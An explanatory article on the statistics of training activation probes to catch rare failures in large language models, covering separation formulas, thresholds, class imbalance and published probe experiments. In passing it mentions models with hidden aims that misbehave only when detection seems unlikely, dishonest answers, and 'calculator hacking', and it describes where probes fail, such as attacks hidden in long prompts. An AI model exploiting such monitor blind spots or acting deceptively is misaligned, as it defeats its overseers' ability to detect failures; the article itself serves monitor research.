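# How many examples it takes to detect rare failures from a large model's internal activations

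## What is a rare failure, and what does a monitor read inside the model?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. To produce each token, it computes long lists of numbers, called its internal activations, which whoever runs the model can record with almost no extra computation. An activation monitor is a small program that takes in these numbers and raises an alarm when they resemble the numbers from past cases of bad behaviour. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research at Google DeepMind behind the monitors that now screen for users asking the company's Gemini models for help with cyberattacks.

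A monitor has to learn from examples, but a developer may have millions of harmless conversations and only a handful of confirmed cases of the worst behaviour. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, call this the "few vs. thousands" regime. They say it could arise because safety training has removed most unsafe behaviour, or because a model has hidden aims and acts on them only when detection seems unlikely. The monitor then has to use those few cases to find a pattern among thousands of numbers, or millions with some methods. Statistical theory can partly answer how many cases that takes, and experiments are needed for the rest.

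A *failure*, or positive example, is a model output or action that the monitor should catch. A run without a failure is a *normal example*, or negative example. The *failure rate* p is the share of runs that are failures. The *failure count* n is the number of confirmed failures available for training, and N is the number of normal examples. The failure rate depends on the model and its users, while the failure count also depends on how long and how well people have searched for failures.

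Some failures are common enough to count, so their rates are known. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used automated graders to label real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Per 100,000 replies, the graders found about 322 with fabricated facts, 35 with "calculator hacking" (the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search), and 4 with disallowed content about self-harm.

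### Activations, layers and probes

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, and each layer produces one activation vector for every token. The *dimension* d is the number of coordinates in that vector. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) studied open models in which d is 4,096 (Llama-3.1-8B), 5,376 (Gemma-3-27B) and 8,192 (Llama-3.3-70B). Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so it produces about 131 million numbers for a conversation of 1,000 tokens.

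No practical monitor learns from all of a model's activations at once. McKenzie and colleagues used only layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, because it did best in an early round of cross-validation. They then had to reduce a sequence of token vectors to one score. The simplest method is to average the vectors over the conversation. Other methods use only the last token or the highest-scoring one, or learn which tokens to weight more heavily.

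The classifier applied to the activations is called the *probe*. A linear probe multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight and adds up the results, and the monitor raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold. With d = 4,096, there are 4,096 weights to learn, plus an offset. Probes are appealing because they need little computation. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to recognise conversations in which the model's answer could do serious real-world harm, and the probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models given the same task, using roughly a millionth of the computation.

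### Two meanings of "number of features"

In ordinary statistics, the features of an activation are its d coordinates. Researchers who study the insides of language models often use "feature" to mean a *latent*, which is one entry in a large learned dictionary. Because a single coordinate tends to respond to many unrelated things, they train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few latents. D is the number of latents in the dictionary.

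*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives the usual form of the rewriting step as c = ReLU(Mx + b). The matrix M turns the activation x into D numbers, b shifts them, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. A second step rebuilds x from c. Training pushes the network to keep few entries of c non-zero, in the hope that each latent will then stand for one recognisable concept.

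D is usually far larger than d. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses dictionaries of about 16,000 and 262,000 latents for Google's Gemma 3 models, and of 32,000 and 128,000 for Llama 3.1 8B. The largest dictionaries that laboratories have trained have millions of latents. Only a small part of a dictionary is active at any moment. In the dictionary Tyagi and Heimersheim used for Gemma-2-9b, about 408 of 16,384 latents are non-zero for a typical activation. The number of failures a monitor for rare failures needs depends on whether its problem has size d, D or 408, and it is not obvious which applies.

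### What the examples are for

Developers use examples to train the probe to recognize failures, to set the threshold score for raising an alarm, and to test the finished monitor. The test examples must not have been used for training or for setting the threshold, because a probe can fit accidental patterns in its training data.

Kramár and colleagues were able to use separate prompts for training, choosing the threshold and testing. They chose the threshold by minimising a weighted sum of errors in which false alarms on ordinary traffic count ten times as much as missed attacks, because real attacks are very rare and an over-sensitive monitor would mostly annoy innocent users.

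This arrangement works poorly with only ten failures, because every failure held back for testing is one fewer for training. In their main experiments, Tyagi and Heimersheim set no failures aside for tuning the probe, reasoning that a developer with a few confirmed cases could not spare them. However, their test set held equal numbers of positive and negative examples, which such a developer would not have. Their experiments therefore measure how well a probe trained on a few failures performs, but a developer with only those failures would find this much harder to measure, because testing requires failures beyond those used for training.

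### How to grade a monitor

Two numbers describe a monitor's performance at a given threshold. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of normal examples that trigger the alarm, and the *detection rate*, or recall, is the share of failures caught. Lowering the threshold raises both. To compare probes without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen normal example. The AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

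A monitor can have a high AUROC and still miss every failure at a low false-alarm rate. Suppose a test set has 1,000 normal examples and ten failures, and 50 of the normal examples score above every failure while the other 950 score below every failure. A random failure then scores higher than a random normal example 95% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.95. But a false-alarm rate of 1% allows only ten false alarms, so the threshold has to be among the scores of the top 50 normal examples, above all ten failures, and the monitor detects none of them. The AUROC averages the detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%, and nearly all of those rates are too high to be useful in practice.

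McKenzie and colleagues' probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91, yet the best of them caught only 43% of the dangerous conversations at a false-alarm rate of 1%. They note that a monitor could tolerate a false-alarm rate of perhaps 20% to 40% if its alarms only send a conversation to a second check that uses more compute. Rare failures may instead require a much stricter threshold, because at a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, a false-alarm rate of 1% produces about a thousand false alarms for every failure that occurs.

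### Two clouds

To calculate how many failures a probe needs, we have to assume something about how activations scatter. The simplest useful assumption is that normal activations scatter around one centre and those from failures around another, with the same Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every direction. The *signal size* Δ is the distance between the two centres divided by σ.

A linear probe flattens the d-dimensional picture onto a line. On that line the *separation* s is the distance between the average score of the failures and the average score of the normal examples, in standard deviations of the score. If the probe's weights point at an angle θ away from the line that joins the two centres, then

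s = Δ cos θ.

A probe that points exactly from one centre to the other has s = Δ, the largest value any probe can reach. The other performance measures follow from s. The AUROC is Φ(s/√2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The detection rate is Φ(s − 2.33) at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and Φ(s − 3.09) at 0.1%.

| Separation s | AUROC | Detection rate at 1% false alarms | Detection rate at 0.1% false alarms |
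|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 9% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 37% | 14% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 75% | 46% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 95% | 82% |

The row for s = 2 is fairly close to what McKenzie and colleagues measured, but their figures are averages over several datasets, so the resemblance doesn't mean much.

The *reference setting* is d = 4,096, the dimension of Llama-3.1-8B, and Δ = 4, with equal noise in every direction. The signal size Δ is an assumption, not a measurement. At this size, a probe with the right direction would catch 95% of failures at a 1% false-alarm rate, so any shortfall comes from error in the learned direction.

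Learning it is hard because a single failure's activation is almost entirely noise. A typical activation lies about √4,096 = 64 standard deviations from its own centre, sixteen times the distance between the two centres. If the shift between the centres is spread evenly over the coordinates, each coordinate moves by only 4/√4,096, or a sixteenth of a standard deviation. Averaging the noise away takes more failures as d grows.

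The noise in real activations is much stronger in some directions than in others, which can make failures harder or easier to detect. A failure that shifts the activations along a low-noise direction, for example, is easier to catch than it would be under the equal-noise model. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard remedy, rescales the directions by their noise before drawing the line between the centres, but it has to estimate that noise first.

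Normal examples don't form one tidy cloud either. *Latent Undertow* (2026) shows that an ordinary typing error rotates the activation at the affected token sharply enough to break a probe that reads only that position. The effect fades over the next few tokens. The clouds can also move. Kramár and colleagues trained a linear probe on the average activation of short prompts, and it missed 14% of attacks in new short prompts but 99% of attacks embedded in very long ones. Training on more short attacks would not have fixed this. The two-cloud model doesn't include such shifts, so its answers apply only to failures that resemble the ones already collected.

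### The arithmetic of waiting

Failures have to happen before anyone can train a monitor on them. At a failure rate p, collecting n failures takes n/p runs on average, so if 1 in 100,000 runs fails, collecting ten failures takes about a million runs. If runs are independent, a million of them will yield fewer than ten failures about 46% of the time. A developer who wants a 95% chance of at least ten needs nearly 1.6 million runs.

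To claim that GPT-5.4 showed no new type of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues had to calculate how common a type must be for their audit to detect it. They had about 700,000 sampled replies and assumed that the audit would detect any type that occurred at least ten times. Ten in 700,000 is 1.4 per 100,000, but a type with that rate would often occur fewer than ten times by chance. Allowing for this, and for as many as ten new types at once, they put the detectable rate at 2.86 per 100,000. A failure with a rate of 1 in 100,000 would have occurred about seven times in their sample, so the audit could have missed it.

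Tests for rare failures often find none. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in m runs is (1 − p)^m, which is close to e^(−pm) when p is small. This chance drops to 5% when pm is about 3, so if m runs produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/m. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Showing that a failure is rarer than 1 in 100,000 at this confidence level takes about 300,000 runs without a failure.

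When failures are very rare, a study may record none simply because it was too small. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) calls this the "empty-tail artifact." If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, a study with 50 trials has a 95% chance of recording no failures. From that result, the rule of three would let the experimenter conclude only that the rate is below about 6%.

A model can pass a large test without a single failure and still fail many times once it is widely used, and *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) bases its approach on this point. A million runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 3 in a million, which would produce 300 failures a day in a service that handles 100 million runs daily. A failure that occurs once in ten million runs has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a test of one million. OpenAI's *Predicting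 model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the practical limit of the company's method at about 1 in 200,000 messages.

All of this assumes that the failure rate holds steady and that somebody recognises each failure, and neither assumption is safe. For the median type of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues found that the rate varied more within a single model's deployment than between one model and its successor, though changes to the models' instructions during deployment may explain part of this. An unrecognised failure does more harm than a wasted run because it enters the training data as a normal example.

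## How does the number of failures needed to train a probe grow with the number of activation dimensions?

The simplest probe for the two-cloud model is the *difference of means*. A developer averages the activations of the n failures and those of the N normal examples, then subtracts the normal average from the failure average to get the probe's weights. The difference between the two true centres would give the best possible probe, but averages over a limited number of examples estimate those centres with some error.

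### The separation formula

Set σ = 1, and let δ be the vector from the normal centre to the failure centre, so that δ has length Δ. An average of n failures misses the failure centre by a random error with variance 1/n in each coordinate. The normal average misses its own centre with variance 1/N in each coordinate. The probe's weights are then

w = δ + e,

where the error e has variance 1/n + 1/N in every coordinate. Adding up the d coordinates gives e a squared length close to d/n + d/N. In thousands of dimensions, a random vector such as e is also nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction, including δ. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared length of w is about Δ² + d/n + d/N. The cosine of the angle between w and δ is the length of δ divided by the length of w, and putting this into s = Δ cos θ gives

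s = Δ² / √(Δ² + d/n + d/N).

With unlimited normal examples, the last term vanishes. In the reference setting (d = 4,096 and Δ = 4), the formula then gives these values:

| Failures n | Separation s | AUROC | Detection rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 6% |
| 100 | 2.12 | 0.93 | 42% |
| 1,000 | 3.57 | 0.99 | 89% |

A probe with exactly the right direction would have s = 4 and catch 95% of failures at a threshold where random guessing would catch 1%. A probe trained on ten failures has an AUROC well above chance but catches only 6% of failures at the same threshold.

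Solving the formula for n, still with unlimited normal examples, gives

n = d s² / (Δ²(Δ² − s²)).

For a fixed signal size and target, the number of failures needed is proportional to d. Each extra coordinate adds the same amount of error to the weights, and only averaging over more failures reduces it. Reaching s = 2 takes about 85 failures at d = 4,096 and about 171 at d = 8,192, the dimension of Llama-3.3-70B. At d = 4,096, training on about 130 failures is enough to catch half of all failures at a 1% false-alarm rate, but catching 90% takes about 1,100.

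The number of failures needed depends even more on the signal size, Δ, than on the dimension. At d = 4,096, reaching s = 2 takes about 364 failures if Δ is 3, 85 if it is 4, 14 if it is 6, and 4 if it is 8. When s is well below Δ, the formula simplifies to s ≈ Δ²√(n/d), so doubling Δ cuts the number of failures needed by a factor of about sixteen. Developers rarely know Δ in advance, so the formula is more useful for predicting how the count grows than for predicting the count for a particular kind of failure.

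In the model, different batches of ten failures typically give separations within about 0.06 of 0.78, because the errors in thousands of coordinates average out. Real batches can differ much more, since ten real failures may include several kinds of misbehaviour with different centres.

### What extra normal examples are worth

Normal examples enter the formula only through the term d/N. If a developer has as many normal examples as failures, d/N equals the failures' error term, d/n, and collecting unlimited normal examples removes d/N but leaves d/n unchanged. Doubling both the failures and the normal examples would have the same effect, because it halves each term. Doubling only the failures would do less, because the error in the normal average would remain. Most of the gain from adding normal examples comes early. With ten failures, s is 0.55 with ten normal examples, 0.74 with 100, and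 0.78 with an unlimited supply.

The same limit appears in a much simpler problem. *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?* (Huang, Wang and Zhu, 2025) simulates a single feature whose average is 0.2 standard deviations higher in rare events than in ordinary cases. When the number of rare events stayed at 100 and the total number of examples rose from 200 to 2,000, the chance of detecting the difference with a statistical test levelled off well below 1. It quickly approached 1 when half of the added examples were events. For a standard comparison of two averages at the 5% significance level, holding the number of events at 100 means the chance rises from about 29% to about 50% and then levels off. Huang and colleagues also proved that the number of rare events determines the precision of a broad family of such tests.

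A worst-case bound for classifiers also depends on the number of failures. *Sharp error bounds for imbalanced classification* (Aghbalou, Portier and Sabourin, 2024) bounds the excess error of classifiers trained to minimise the average of the error rates on the two classes. For m runs with failure rate p, the bound shrinks like √(v/(pm)), apart from logarithmic factors, where pm is the expected number of failures and v measures how flexible the classifier is. Earlier bounds shrank like 1/(p√m). With a million runs and a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, 1/(p√m) equals 100, which is too large to be useful because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

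For a linear probe, v is roughly d, so the bound again depends on the ratio of dimensions to failures. But the bound has to hold for every possible arrangement of the data, and it applies only when there are more than v failures, so it gives no guarantee for ten failures in 4,096 dimensions. Aghbalou and colleagues also proved a faster rate of 1/(pm) under an additional condition, with the failure count again replacing the total number of examples.

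A developer can also use normal examples to estimate how noise differs across directions, which the equal-noise formula ignores. Linear discriminant analysis rescales the directions by their noise using the *covariance matrix*, which records how much each coordinate varies and how each pair varies together. At d = 4,096, this matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, far too many to estimate from ten failures. But if failures scatter around their centre in the same way as normal examples scatter around theirs, the developer can estimate the whole matrix from normal examples.

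Radar engineers faced this problem when they had to detect a known signal in noise whose covariance they could only estimate from signal-free samples. In 1974, Reed, Mallett and Brennan showed that an estimate from K such samples keeps, on average, a share (K + 2 − d)/(K + 1) of the squared separation that the true covariance would give. Their rule of thumb is to use about 2d samples, which keeps about half. For d = 4,096, keeping half takes about 8,200 normal examples and keeping 90% takes about 41,000. A developer with ordinary traffic can easily collect either number. The radar result assumes that the signal's direction is known. For a rare failure, the direction has to be estimated from the failures' average, and the error in that average adds to the loss.

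### Logistic regression when one class is almost infinite

Developers more often train probes by *logistic regression*, which models the probability that an activation x comes from a failure as 1/(1 + e^(−(α + β·x))). They choose the offset α and the weights β that make the observed labels most probable (the maximum-likelihood fit). This method seems like it should get more out of a few failures than a simple average does, because each failure enters the calculation separately.

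With enough normal data, this advantage disappears. Owen (2007), in *Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, kept the rare examples fixed and let the number of normal ones grow without limit. The offset α falls towards minus infinity, as it must when failures become a vanishing share of the data, but under mild conditions the weights β settle at a finite limit. That limit depends on the rare examples only through their average x̄. If the normal activations are Gaussian with centre μ₀ and covariance Σ₀, the limit is

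β = Σ₀⁻¹(x̄ − μ₀),

which is the difference of means after rescaling the directions by their noise. With equal noise it is just the difference of means, so the separation formula applies to it unchanged.

Owen tried this on 29,812 chemical compounds, with six measurements for each. Of these, 608 were active against a biological target. He replaced all 608 with one made-up compound that had their average measurements and fitted the model again. None of the six weights moved by more than about a fifth of its standard error. So if two kinds of failure shift the activations in opposite directions, their average may lie close to the normal centre, and a probe fitted as a monitor will then miss both.

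A real dataset may be far from Owen's limit. Goldman and Zhang (2022), in *Asymptotic Inference for Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, calculated how many normal examples it takes to get close. For a single Gaussian feature, the number grows exponentially with the squared distance between the failures' average and the normal centre. At a distance of three standard deviations, they estimate that an accuracy of 0.1 in the weight requires roughly 100 million normal examples, though their variance formula gives about 8 million.

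In thousands of dimensions, the requirement is impossible to meet in practice. The average of ten failures in the reference setting lies about 20.6 standard deviations from the normal centre, almost entirely because of noise that remains after averaging. This makes the exponential factor a number with 185 digits. A developer who wants the limiting weights is therefore better off calculating Σ₀⁻¹(x̄ − μ₀) directly from the averages and the estimated covariance.

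Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, studied the easier case where the dimension stays fixed and the number of rare events grows, but more slowly than the total number of examples. The error in the weights then shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of events, however large the total is. Discarding most of the normal examples loses no precision in the limit if the remaining ones still far outnumber the events, but cutting them to about the same number as the events does.

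Developers sometimes do the opposite and copy each failure many times to balance the classes. Copies add no information, and Wang proved that copying failures a random number of times can make the estimates less precise than leaving the data alone. Random copying gives some failures more weight than others for no reason.

### Perfect scores on the training data

A probe trained on ten failures looks excellent when its developer tests it on the same ten. Each of those failures contributed to the average used to set the probe's weights, so the weights contain part of that failure's noise. In the reference setting, a new failure scores 0.78 standard deviations above the normal average, as in the table above, while a failure from the training set scores about 20.6 standard deviations above it. The highest score among a trillion normal examples would be only about 7 standard deviations above it.

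Data are *linearly separable* when some linear probe puts every failure on one side of a threshold and every normal example on the other. Ten failures in 4,096 dimensions are separable from any number of normal examples that anyone could collect, even if the ten are ordinary runs mislabelled as failures. Perfect separation of the training data is therefore no evidence that the probe has found a real difference between failures and normal examples.

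Perfect separation also leaves logistic regression without a maximum-likelihood fit. If a probe separates the data perfectly, doubling all its weights and its offset moves every predicted probability closer to the correct label, and each further doubling improves the fit again. As Owen recounts, Silvapulle showed in 1981 that when no measurement is redundant, a unique finite fit exists if the region spanned by the failures overlaps the region spanned by the normal examples, and no fit exists otherwise.

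Candès and Sur later showed that in high dimensions, with balanced classes and features unrelated to the labels, the fit exists only if the total number of examples exceeds about 2d, which is 8,192 in the reference setting. Imbalance raises this requirement. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (Lyu, Zhou and Zhong, 2025) gives a general condition, which implies that with 1,000 failures and no signal, a developer would need roughly 40,000 normal examples for the fit to exist. A real signal raises the requirement further, because it makes the classes easier to separate.

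Software usually returns an answer anyway, because it adds a penalty on large weights or stops after a set number of steps. The most common penalty, called *ridge*, is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. As the penalty shrinks towards zero on separable data, the probe's direction approaches that of the *support vector machine*, the linear classifier that leaves the widest gap between the two classes. Training in small steps without a penalty leads to the same direction. Results about support vector machines therefore apply to many probes described as logistic regression.

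Lyu and colleagues used this connection to explain why overfitting hurts the rare class most. They simulated 10,000 examples in 4,000 dimensions, with the two classes centred 3.5 standard deviations apart. The minority class had 15% of the examples, or about 1,500, which is far more than a monitor for rare failures is likely to have. A support vector machine still separated the training data perfectly. On new data, each class's scores followed a bell curve, and the two curves overlapped. On the training data, the overlapping parts of the curves were cut off, because training had moved every example that would have fallen in the gap between the classes, or beyond it, to the edge of the gap. This happened to more than half of the minority examples.

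This happens because the classifier can move training scores only a limited amount away from where new examples would fall, and both classes share that limit. The squared movement, averaged over all examples, cannot exceed d divided by the number of examples. Moving every minority example a long way adds little to this average because there are so few of them. The widest gap therefore comes from placing the boundary close to the minority class and moving the minority training examples to the correct side. New minority examples are not moved this way, so many of them land on the wrong side.

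The pattern also appears in real data. Lyu and colleagues found it in gene-expression measurements, in image features, and in 768-dimensional features that the language model BERT computed from film reviews. The film-review test, which had 6,377 examples of which 2% were negative, is the closest of their tests to an activation probe. Their theory assumes equal noise in every direction, and they offer only a conjecture for data that is much noisier in some directions.

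### Misplaced thresholds

A probe can point in a useful direction and still miss every failure because its threshold is in the wrong place. An obvious threshold is the midpoint between the average scores of the training failures and the normal examples. With ten failures in the reference setting, noise shifts the failures' average so far that new failures score on average 9.5 standard deviations below the midpoint. Normal examples score 10.3 below it on average, so the probe classifies everything as normal.

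*New Hard-thresholding Rules based on Data Splitting in High-dimensional Imbalanced Classification* (Mojiri, Khalili and Hamadani, 2022) proves a general form of this result for linear discriminant analysis with a known covariance matrix. The theorem covers a minority class whose share of the data shrinks to zero while the number of dimensions per minority example grows without limit. If Δ²√(n/d) also tends to zero, the error rate falls to zero on the majority class and rises to 100% on the minority class. This quantity is the approximate separation for small n given earlier, so the theorem describes the case where the probe's direction becomes worthless too. Mojiri and colleagues also found that with a fixed number of dimensions, the effect of imbalance disappears as the data grow.

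With more failures, the probe's direction can be good while its threshold still makes it miss most failures. At n = 100 in the reference setting, a probe with the midpoint threshold catches about 5% of failures, with fewer than one false alarm in 10,000 normal examples. The same probe catches 42% if the developer lowers the threshold until 1% of normal examples trigger it. With the midpoint threshold, the probe catches 50% of failures only once n reaches d/Δ², which is 256 failures.

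Lyu and colleagues found two boundaries of this kind for the support vector machine. Their theorem lets the dimension, the imbalance and the signal size grow together, so it gives rates of growth and leaves out constant factors. Written in terms of the failure count n, it has these cases:

| Failures available | Ordinary threshold | Shifted threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Far more than d/Δ² | Both error rates fall to zero | Not needed |
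| Between d/Δ⁴ and d/Δ² | Misses almost every failure | Both error rates fall to zero |
| Far fewer than d/Δ⁴ | No better than chance | No better than chance |

In the reference setting, d/Δ⁴ is 16 and d/Δ² is 256. These rough markers fit the separation formula, in which s passes 1 at about 17 failures.

The remedy in the middle case, *margin rebalancing*, moves the boundary away from the rare class. Lyu and colleagues proved that for a support vector machine on separable data, it changes only the offset, not the weights. It therefore cannot improve the AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold. A developer can get the same benefit without special training by setting the threshold from the scores of fresh normal examples. In simulations by Lyu and colleagues, the probabilities a probe reports also became more inflated as the imbalance grew, even with the best offset.

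### Ten events per variable

A common rule of thumb in medical statistics is to have at least ten cases of the rarer outcome for every variable in a logistic regression. By this rule, a logistic regression probe on 4,096 activation dimensions would need at least 40,960 failures. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, collecting them would take about four billion runs.

The rule correctly compares the number of events, rather than the total number of examples, with the number of variables. But its constant is far too strict for a monitor in the reference setting, where 40,960 failures would give s = 3.99 and about 1,100 already give 3.6. Medical researchers usually want to know the effect of each variable, such as age or blood pressure, so they need every weight to be accurate, while a monitor needs only the weighted sum to be accurate. With 1,000 failures and the shift spread evenly over the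 coordinates, the error in a typical weight is about half the size of the weight, yet the probe detects 89% of failures at a 1% false-alarm rate.

The number of failures needed per dimension depends on the signal size, Δ, so no single constant works for every signal. To reach 90% of the best possible separation, a difference-of-means probe needs about 4.3/Δ² failures per dimension, which is 4.3 at Δ = 1 and 0.27 at Δ = 4. The rule of ten failures per dimension is safe for weak signals but calls for far more than necessary for strong ones.

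### Effective dimension

Noise in real activations is uneven, so training a probe can take a small fraction of the failures expected from the number of dimensions, d, if the developer uses the right kind of probe and the failure shows up in the right place.

The ridge penalty makes the calculation concrete. Rotate the coordinates so that the noise in each direction is independent of the others, and let vᵢ be its variance in direction i. A simple ridge version of the difference-of-means probe divides the difference between the averages in each direction by vᵢ + λ, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With ample normal data, the error of the failures' average in direction i has variance vᵢ/n. After the division, this direction adds (vᵢ/(vᵢ + λ))²/n to the variance of the score. Adding up all the directions gives d_eff/n, where

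d_eff = Σᵢ (vᵢ/(vᵢ + λ))²

is the *effective dimension*. A direction with variance far above λ counts as almost one full dimension, and a direction with variance far below λ counts as almost nothing. Without a penalty every direction counts fully and d_eff = d.

The penalty has a price, because it also shrinks any signal that lies in the quiet directions. Suppose that the failure shifts activations along a single direction j, and write h = vⱼ/(vⱼ + λ) for the fraction that direction keeps. The separation is then

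s = Δ² / √(Δ² + d_eff/(n h²)),

with Δ measured in standard deviations of the noise along direction j. This is the original formula with d_eff/h² in place of d.

Suppose the noisiest of 4,096 directions has variance 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. A penalty of λ = 0.01 then gives an effective dimension of about 97. The table compares three probes, each trained on ten failures with Δ = 4. The first fully rescales every direction by its noise, the ridge probe does so partly, and the plain difference of means does not rescale.

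| Direction of the failure, by noise rank | s with full rescaling | s with ridge, λ = 0.01 | s with plain difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.78 | 3.14 | 3.98 |
| 20th | 0.78 | 2.92 | 1.77 |
| 100th | 0.78 | 2.16 | 0.39 |
| 1,000th | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.04 |

For a failure along the 20th direction, the ridge probe catches about 72% of failures at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 6% with full rescaling. Three failures would be enough for s = 2, where the equal-noise calculation gave 85. This may partly explain why Tyagi and Heimersheim reported reliable probes from a handful of positive examples. Large values of Δ would have the same effect, and we can't distinguish the two explanations from the formula alone. A third possibility is that the failure involves only a few coordinates or latents, in which case the number of failures that suitable methods need grows with the logarithm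 of the dimension.

The bottom row shows that the same penalty can also hurt. Along the 1,000th direction, the ridge probe does worse than full rescaling, and the plain difference of means is close to useless, because noise from the high-variance directions overwhelms a shift that is large relative to the normal spread along its own direction. In this example, the ridge probe is the better choice only for failures along roughly the first 550 directions. A developer can measure the variances from normal examples alone, but can't use those examples to predict which direction a failure will take. With only ten failures, choosing λ by trial would also mean leaving some of them out of training.

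## How many failures have activation probes needed in experiments?

The separation formula requires a signal size that developers rarely know, so its forecasts for real failures need testing. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes on 1 to 150 positive examples, using two tasks with plenty of labelled data so that they could measure how well the probes worked.

In one task, Gemma-2-9b read emails from the Enron-Spam dataset, and the probes had to pick out the spam. The training data included 1,750 normal emails. In the other task, the probes had to recognise dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B on MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict their beliefs. This task had only 340 normal examples.

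For each number of positives, Tyagi and Heimersheim compared balanced training, with as many normal examples as positives, to imbalanced training, with all the normal examples. They repeated the comparison with ten random seeds. Their linear probe was a logistic regression with a ridge penalty. They also tried an attention probe, which learns which tokens to weight most, a logistic regression on the latents of a sparse autoencoder, and a probe that compares the direction of a new activation with that of each class average.

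Imbalanced training raised the AUROC by 0.045 and 0.055 on the two tasks when there were one to ten positives, but by almost nothing when there were 50 to 150. These figures are differences between two ways of training, and the paper gives the absolute scores at 1, 3 and 10 positives only as points on charts. A gain of 0.05 could take a probe from 0.60 to 0.65, which would still be poor, or from 0.93 to 0.98.

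### Are extra normal examples worth a doubling?

According to the separation formula, adding normal examples to a balanced training set helps at most as much as doubling the set's size. Both experiments had enough normal examples to come close to this limit when positives were scarce. With ten positives, using all 1,750 normal emails should work as well as using a balanced set with 19.9 examples per class. With ten positives and the 340 normal examples of the dishonesty task, the equivalent is 19.4 examples per class.

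The AUROC gain from imbalanced training depends on the signal size Δ and the effective dimension, which counts only the directions whose noise still affects the probe. The table gives the predicted gain with 1,750 normal examples in three settings.

| Positives n | Reference setting (d = 4,096, Δ = 4) | Stronger signal (d = 4,096, Δ = 8) | Few effective dimensions (10, Δ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
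| 3 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 0.07 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| 150 | 0.04 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |

Over the first three rows, the gains predicted under the three settings average about 0.04, 0.06 and 0.04, all roughly compatible with the measured gains for one to ten positives. The predictions differ at 50 to 150 positives, where the reference setting predicts that imbalanced training should still help about as much as before or more. In the experiments it hardly helped, so the reference setting underestimates how fast a probe learns for spam and dishonesty.

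In the dishonesty task, part of the explanation is that the normal examples ran out. A balanced set with 150 positives already uses 150 of the 340 normal examples, and adding the rest is equivalent to enlarging the balanced set only from 150 to 208 examples per class. This can't explain the spam result, because adding the remaining emails should have been equivalent to an increase from 150 to 276 per class. More likely, 50 positives had already brought the spam probe's direction close to the best it could be.

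The best direction may still have been a poor one. With a signal size of 8 and all the normal examples, the formula gives an AUROC of 0.98 at ten positives, and the score keeps rising towards 1. With ten effective dimensions and a signal size of 2, it gives 0.90 at ten positives and can never exceed 0.92, a score that corresponds to catching 37% of failures at a 1% false-alarm rate. The gain from extra normal data disappears in both cases, so a developer who sees it disappear can infer that more examples of the same kind won't help much, but can't infer whether the monitor is good enough.

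### When normal examples get in the way

According to the formula, extra normal examples can help only a little but can never hurt. The attention probes were an exception: on the spam data, their AUROC was lower with imbalanced training. Balanced training often gave them a high detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate. Tyagi and Heimersheim suggest that large numbers of normal examples overwhelm these probes.

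The formula describes a probe that receives one vector per text. An attention probe also has to learn which tokens reveal a failure, and it can learn this only from the positives. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) gives the same explanation for a similar problem, arguing that when positives are rare, training puts little pressure on the probe to attend to the tokens that matter.

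Their experiments also include some absolute scores on naturally imbalanced data. Six open models answered prompts from two safety datasets, BeaverTails and Toxic-chat, and a separate classifier labelled each answer as safe or unsafe. Between 2% and 12.2% of the BeaverTails answers were unsafe, depending on the model, so the 600 training prompts gave roughly 12 to 73 positives. Ordinary linear probes reached an average AUROC of 0.965 on BeaverTails and 0.886 on Toxic-chat. In the reference setting, a dozen positives would give only about 0.73. However, each test set had only 200 prompts, so a model with a 2% rate had about four unsafe test answers, and the score for any single model is very uncertain.

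*Class weighting*, a common response to imbalance, multiplies the training penalty for errors on the rare class so that both classes count equally in total. Bakker and Louizos tested it on probes whose inputs are each activation's angular distances to a fixed set of reference examples, which lets a probe trained on one model run on another. For linear probes, weighting didn't help overall and tended to make transfer to other models worse. For a neural network with 64 hidden units, it lowered the AUROC after transfer from 0.765 to 0.740 on BeaverTails and from 0.780 to 0.777 on Toxic-chat. The detection rate at a 10% false-alarm rate also fell, by about 4 points on BeaverTails and 2.5 on Toxic-chat.

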